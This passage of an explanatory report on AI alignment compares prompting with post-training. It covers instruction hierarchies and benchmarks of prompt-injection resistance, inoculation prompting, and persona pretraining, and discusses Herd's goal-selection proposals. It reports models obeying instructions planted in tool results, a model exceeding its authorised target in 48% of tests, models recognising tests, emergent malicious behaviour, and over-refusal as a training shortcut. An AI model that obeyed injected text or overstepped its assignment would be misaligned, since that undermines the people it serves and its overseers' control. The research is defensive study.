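This count understates the importance of post-training. The pretrained model was always given the post-trained model's answer up to that point, and once a reply to a would-be poisoner begins with "I cannot", almost any model will continue with a refusal. A 100-token reply would contain about eight tokens that the pretrained model ranked below third, and one of those could determine whether the poisoner gets help.

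Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and another model scores the answers from 1 to 10:

| | First answer, prompt only | First answer, post-trained | Follow-up, prompt only | Follow-up, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
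| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt matched post-training on the older model's first answers but fell well behind on the newer models, especially in follow-ups. This was partly because its examples were all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the post-trained version's 7.73. Adding more good examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30.

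Some of the ability needed no examples. With suitable settings for choosing each token, one pretrained Mistral model scored 6.61 without any prompt and 7.00 with Lin's prompt.

Zhao and colleagues then paired each question in the prompt with the answer to a different question. With six such examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got without examples. Random labels had done much less harm in Min's classification experiments. In Zhao's experiment, the model may have learned from the mismatched pairs that an assistant's replies don't address the question. If so, examples meant to bring out good assistant behavior can also teach the model a bad habit.

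MT-Bench measures how useful an answer is, so we can infer little about values from its scores. Lin and colleagues also didn't recommend their prompt as a general replacement for post-training, and thought that programming, mathematics and agents might still require post-training.

### What would each answer mean for a new rule?

Suppose a hospital tells its assistant to keep patients' appointments secret from their relatives, even from relatives who pay the bills.

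If prompts only select existing goals, a rule in a prompt will work to the extent that training supplied a character who follows it. If a hospital's prompt set a norm that no character in the training text had followed, the hospital would get the closest norm that some character had. Text later in the context could also select a different character, as many-shot jailbreaks do.

If prompts can combine existing concepts into new goals, the hospital's rule may be entirely new, because the model already knows what appointments, relatives and secrets are. The hospital then depends on the model's understanding of each concept. The hospital may not have considered whether a former husband counts as a relative, and the model's answer will depend on concepts it learned in training.

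If models can acquire norms from context, a hospital could teach a model a norm that the hospital can't put into words, for example by including a thousand past rulings from its ethics board in the prompt. But the model would also learn from a thousand invented rulings in a file uploaded by a stranger. A greater ability to learn from prompts therefore gives the hospital more reason to worry about everything else the model reads.

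In all three cases, the hospital needs the model to prioritize the hospital's instructions over other text. The basic design of a language model doesn't ensure this, because the instructions and the stranger's file are both just tokens in the context window.

### Do privileged instructions hold?

Developers try to train this precedence into their models. An instruction hierarchy, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define it, ranks instructions by how much the model should trust their source, with the system prompt first, then the developer, the user and the output of tools such as web searches. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models in 2024 to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and ignore those that conflicted. Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, used reinforcement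 learning on such conflicts to raise GPT-5-Mini's score for respecting the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut in this training.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked for something that the system prompt ruled out. In others, the result of a tool contained an instruction that the user hadn't given. The table shows how often some of the models kept to the higher-ranking instruction:

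| | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Without a conflict, the models succeeded more than 96% of the time on average, so most failures came from the conflicts. Resistance also varied with the kind of instruction. When a tool result contained an instruction to disclose information, models resisted it 80.3% of the time, but they resisted instructions to change the form of their answer, such as its language, only 49.8% of the time.

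Stronger wording helped some models. Adding an instruction to ignore override attempts raised average compliance with the system prompt from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about tool results raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9% but left Qwen3-235B's at about 5%. Wording can thus make a prompt harder to override, but only in a model that training has prepared to follow the warning. Each test had only one user message, so the scores don't show whether a model would keep following an instruction over the long sequences of actions in which agents' goals drift.

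*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that when the system prompt and the user conflicted, some of the eight models tested favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity indicated which instruction it would follow. Adding a vector to that activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The researchers tested this on only four conflicts, all about matters such as formatting and wording, so it may not carry over to conflicts about safety.

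Training can also make a model better at staying within the limits of an assignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test in which a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A few days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and advised readers to consider the evidence that the model sometimes recognises tests.

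### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use prompts during training to influence what later prompts can select. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model picks up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model mostly learned just the capitals, and answered in English without the instruction.

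The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of it. When tested without the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code, but they gave far fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions than models trained on the code alone.

Marks and colleagues explain this by what each training example implies about the assistant. Suppose, as before, that one possible assistant in a hundred is malicious and that malicious ones are five times as likely as the others to write insecure code. Ten independent examples multiply the odds of malice by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. But if the prompt asks for insecure code, an obliging assistant will write it too. If malicious assistants are only 1.1 times as likely to write it in that case, the same ten examples raise the probability of malice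 from 1% to about 2.6%.

Tan and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation, that the instruction makes the training data less surprising. In standard training, the push to raise the score of the correct next token is proportional to

1 − p,

where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so there is little reason for the weights to change. The two explanations are compatible, since a good predictor finds an action less surprising once it has a reason to expect it.

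Either way, the instruction has to bring out the trait. A control prompt that resembled an effective one but left out the flaw in the code didn't work. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

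This requirement limits the method. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour, the better it protects against it, so developers can compare prompts with little effort before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to bring out harmful traits, perhaps because post-trained models refuse to show them. In this report's terms, an instruction can only account for a trait it can select.

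Inoculation doesn't remove the trait either. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still show broad misalignment when given the system prompt "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training. Inoculation seems to make the model less likely to adopt the bad character by default, but leave that character available.

It also relies on the model connecting the behaviour with the instruction that excused it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows how this can fail, describing models that gave unsafe or discriminatory answers after training on replies that had been appropriate in their original contexts. A developer checking each training example separately would find nothing to remove.

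### Adding a persona during pretraining

Inoculation starts with a model that has already learned its characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) instead added the desired character to the pretraining text. A language model wrote first-person comments on a tenth of about 500 million documents, as an assistant reflecting on each document in the light of a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. Post-training then taught the models to answer users in the same character's voice.

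Minder and colleagues compared models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, models trained on them only near the end, and ordinary models trained without them. The largest models had 3 billion parameters. At that size, the models trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the constitution 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and 19 points less often than the models trained on them only near the end. In smaller models with less training, these differences were only about 2 and 4 points. However, adding the comments only near the end was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

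The benefit in the dilemmas appeared only if post-training used answers that matched the character from pretraining. Minder and colleagues call this link persona binding. In one test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early starters still cited that article about a fifth as often as usual, while the ordinary model never did. Post-training had apparently selected a character along with details that only pretraining had taught, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

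The character's values also held up better than its refusals. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity that leads to refusal, jailbreaks worked on all the models, but the models that started early still scored higher on the constitution and the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry lessons had a similar effect. Direct harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and mixing in 5% of safety examples brought the rate back down.

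The experiments by Minder and colleagues support the claim that the text a model learns from early on affects which characters a developer can later call up. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". The post-training consisted of 300,000 single exchanges without any reinforcement learning, and the tests of values compared the probabilities of set answers instead of observing what a model did. The main comparisons also didn't include an ordinary model with the constitution in its prompt, which would show how much of the benefit a prompt could provide by itself.

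### Choosing a goal that the system already understands

Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, argues in *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) that developers should rely on selection. They should let a system learn about the world first and then choose its goal from the concepts it has formed. He contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which tries to build up a goal by rewarding examples of good behaviour. He compares reinforcement learning to teaching an alien the meaning of "kindness" by showing it kind acts, from which it might conclude that we mean something more like charity. If the alien already has the concept, Herd thinks it would be safer to read its mind and say "that!" at the right moment, or to use the word in a shared language.

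Herd groups three existing plans under this idea. Steve Byrnes's plan is to find a concept inside a trained system and connect it directly to the part that assigns value. John Wentworth's is to redirect a search process inside the network towards a chosen concept. The third, which Herd finds especially promising, is to state the goal in plain language for an agent built around a language model. This is in effect alignment by prompt, with added checks on the agent's reasoning.

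One reader objected that understanding a goal doesn't make a system care about it. A child may know that hitting is wrong because his mother told him, but he acts on it because he is attached to her. Herd replied that telling a child only suggests a goal, whereas developers could edit an AI system's weights so that it valued the concept itself. That answers the objection for Byrnes's plan but not for a goal in a prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. A prompted agent must already tend to follow its instructions, and that tendency usually comes from post-training.

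Another reader pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback may also work by selecting from what a model already knows. Herd agreed and wondered whether he had chosen the wrong name for his method. His method would then differ in that it states the goal explicitly, so people can examine it before the system acts on it.

Herd acknowledges that a system's concept of human flourishing might differ from ours, or come to differ as the system keeps learning. He therefore prefers a simpler goal, such as ensuring that a particular team can shut the system down and correct it. A model is more likely to understand such a goal well, and the team could then repair other mistakes.

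In a later post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd worries that a more capable system might reason at length about whatever goals it had, reach conclusions far from anything in its training, and keep them in memory. Those conclusions would enter the context after the original instructions and could change how the system interprets those instructions, so a developer who relies on a prompt would have to worry about the system's own writing as well as text from strangers.
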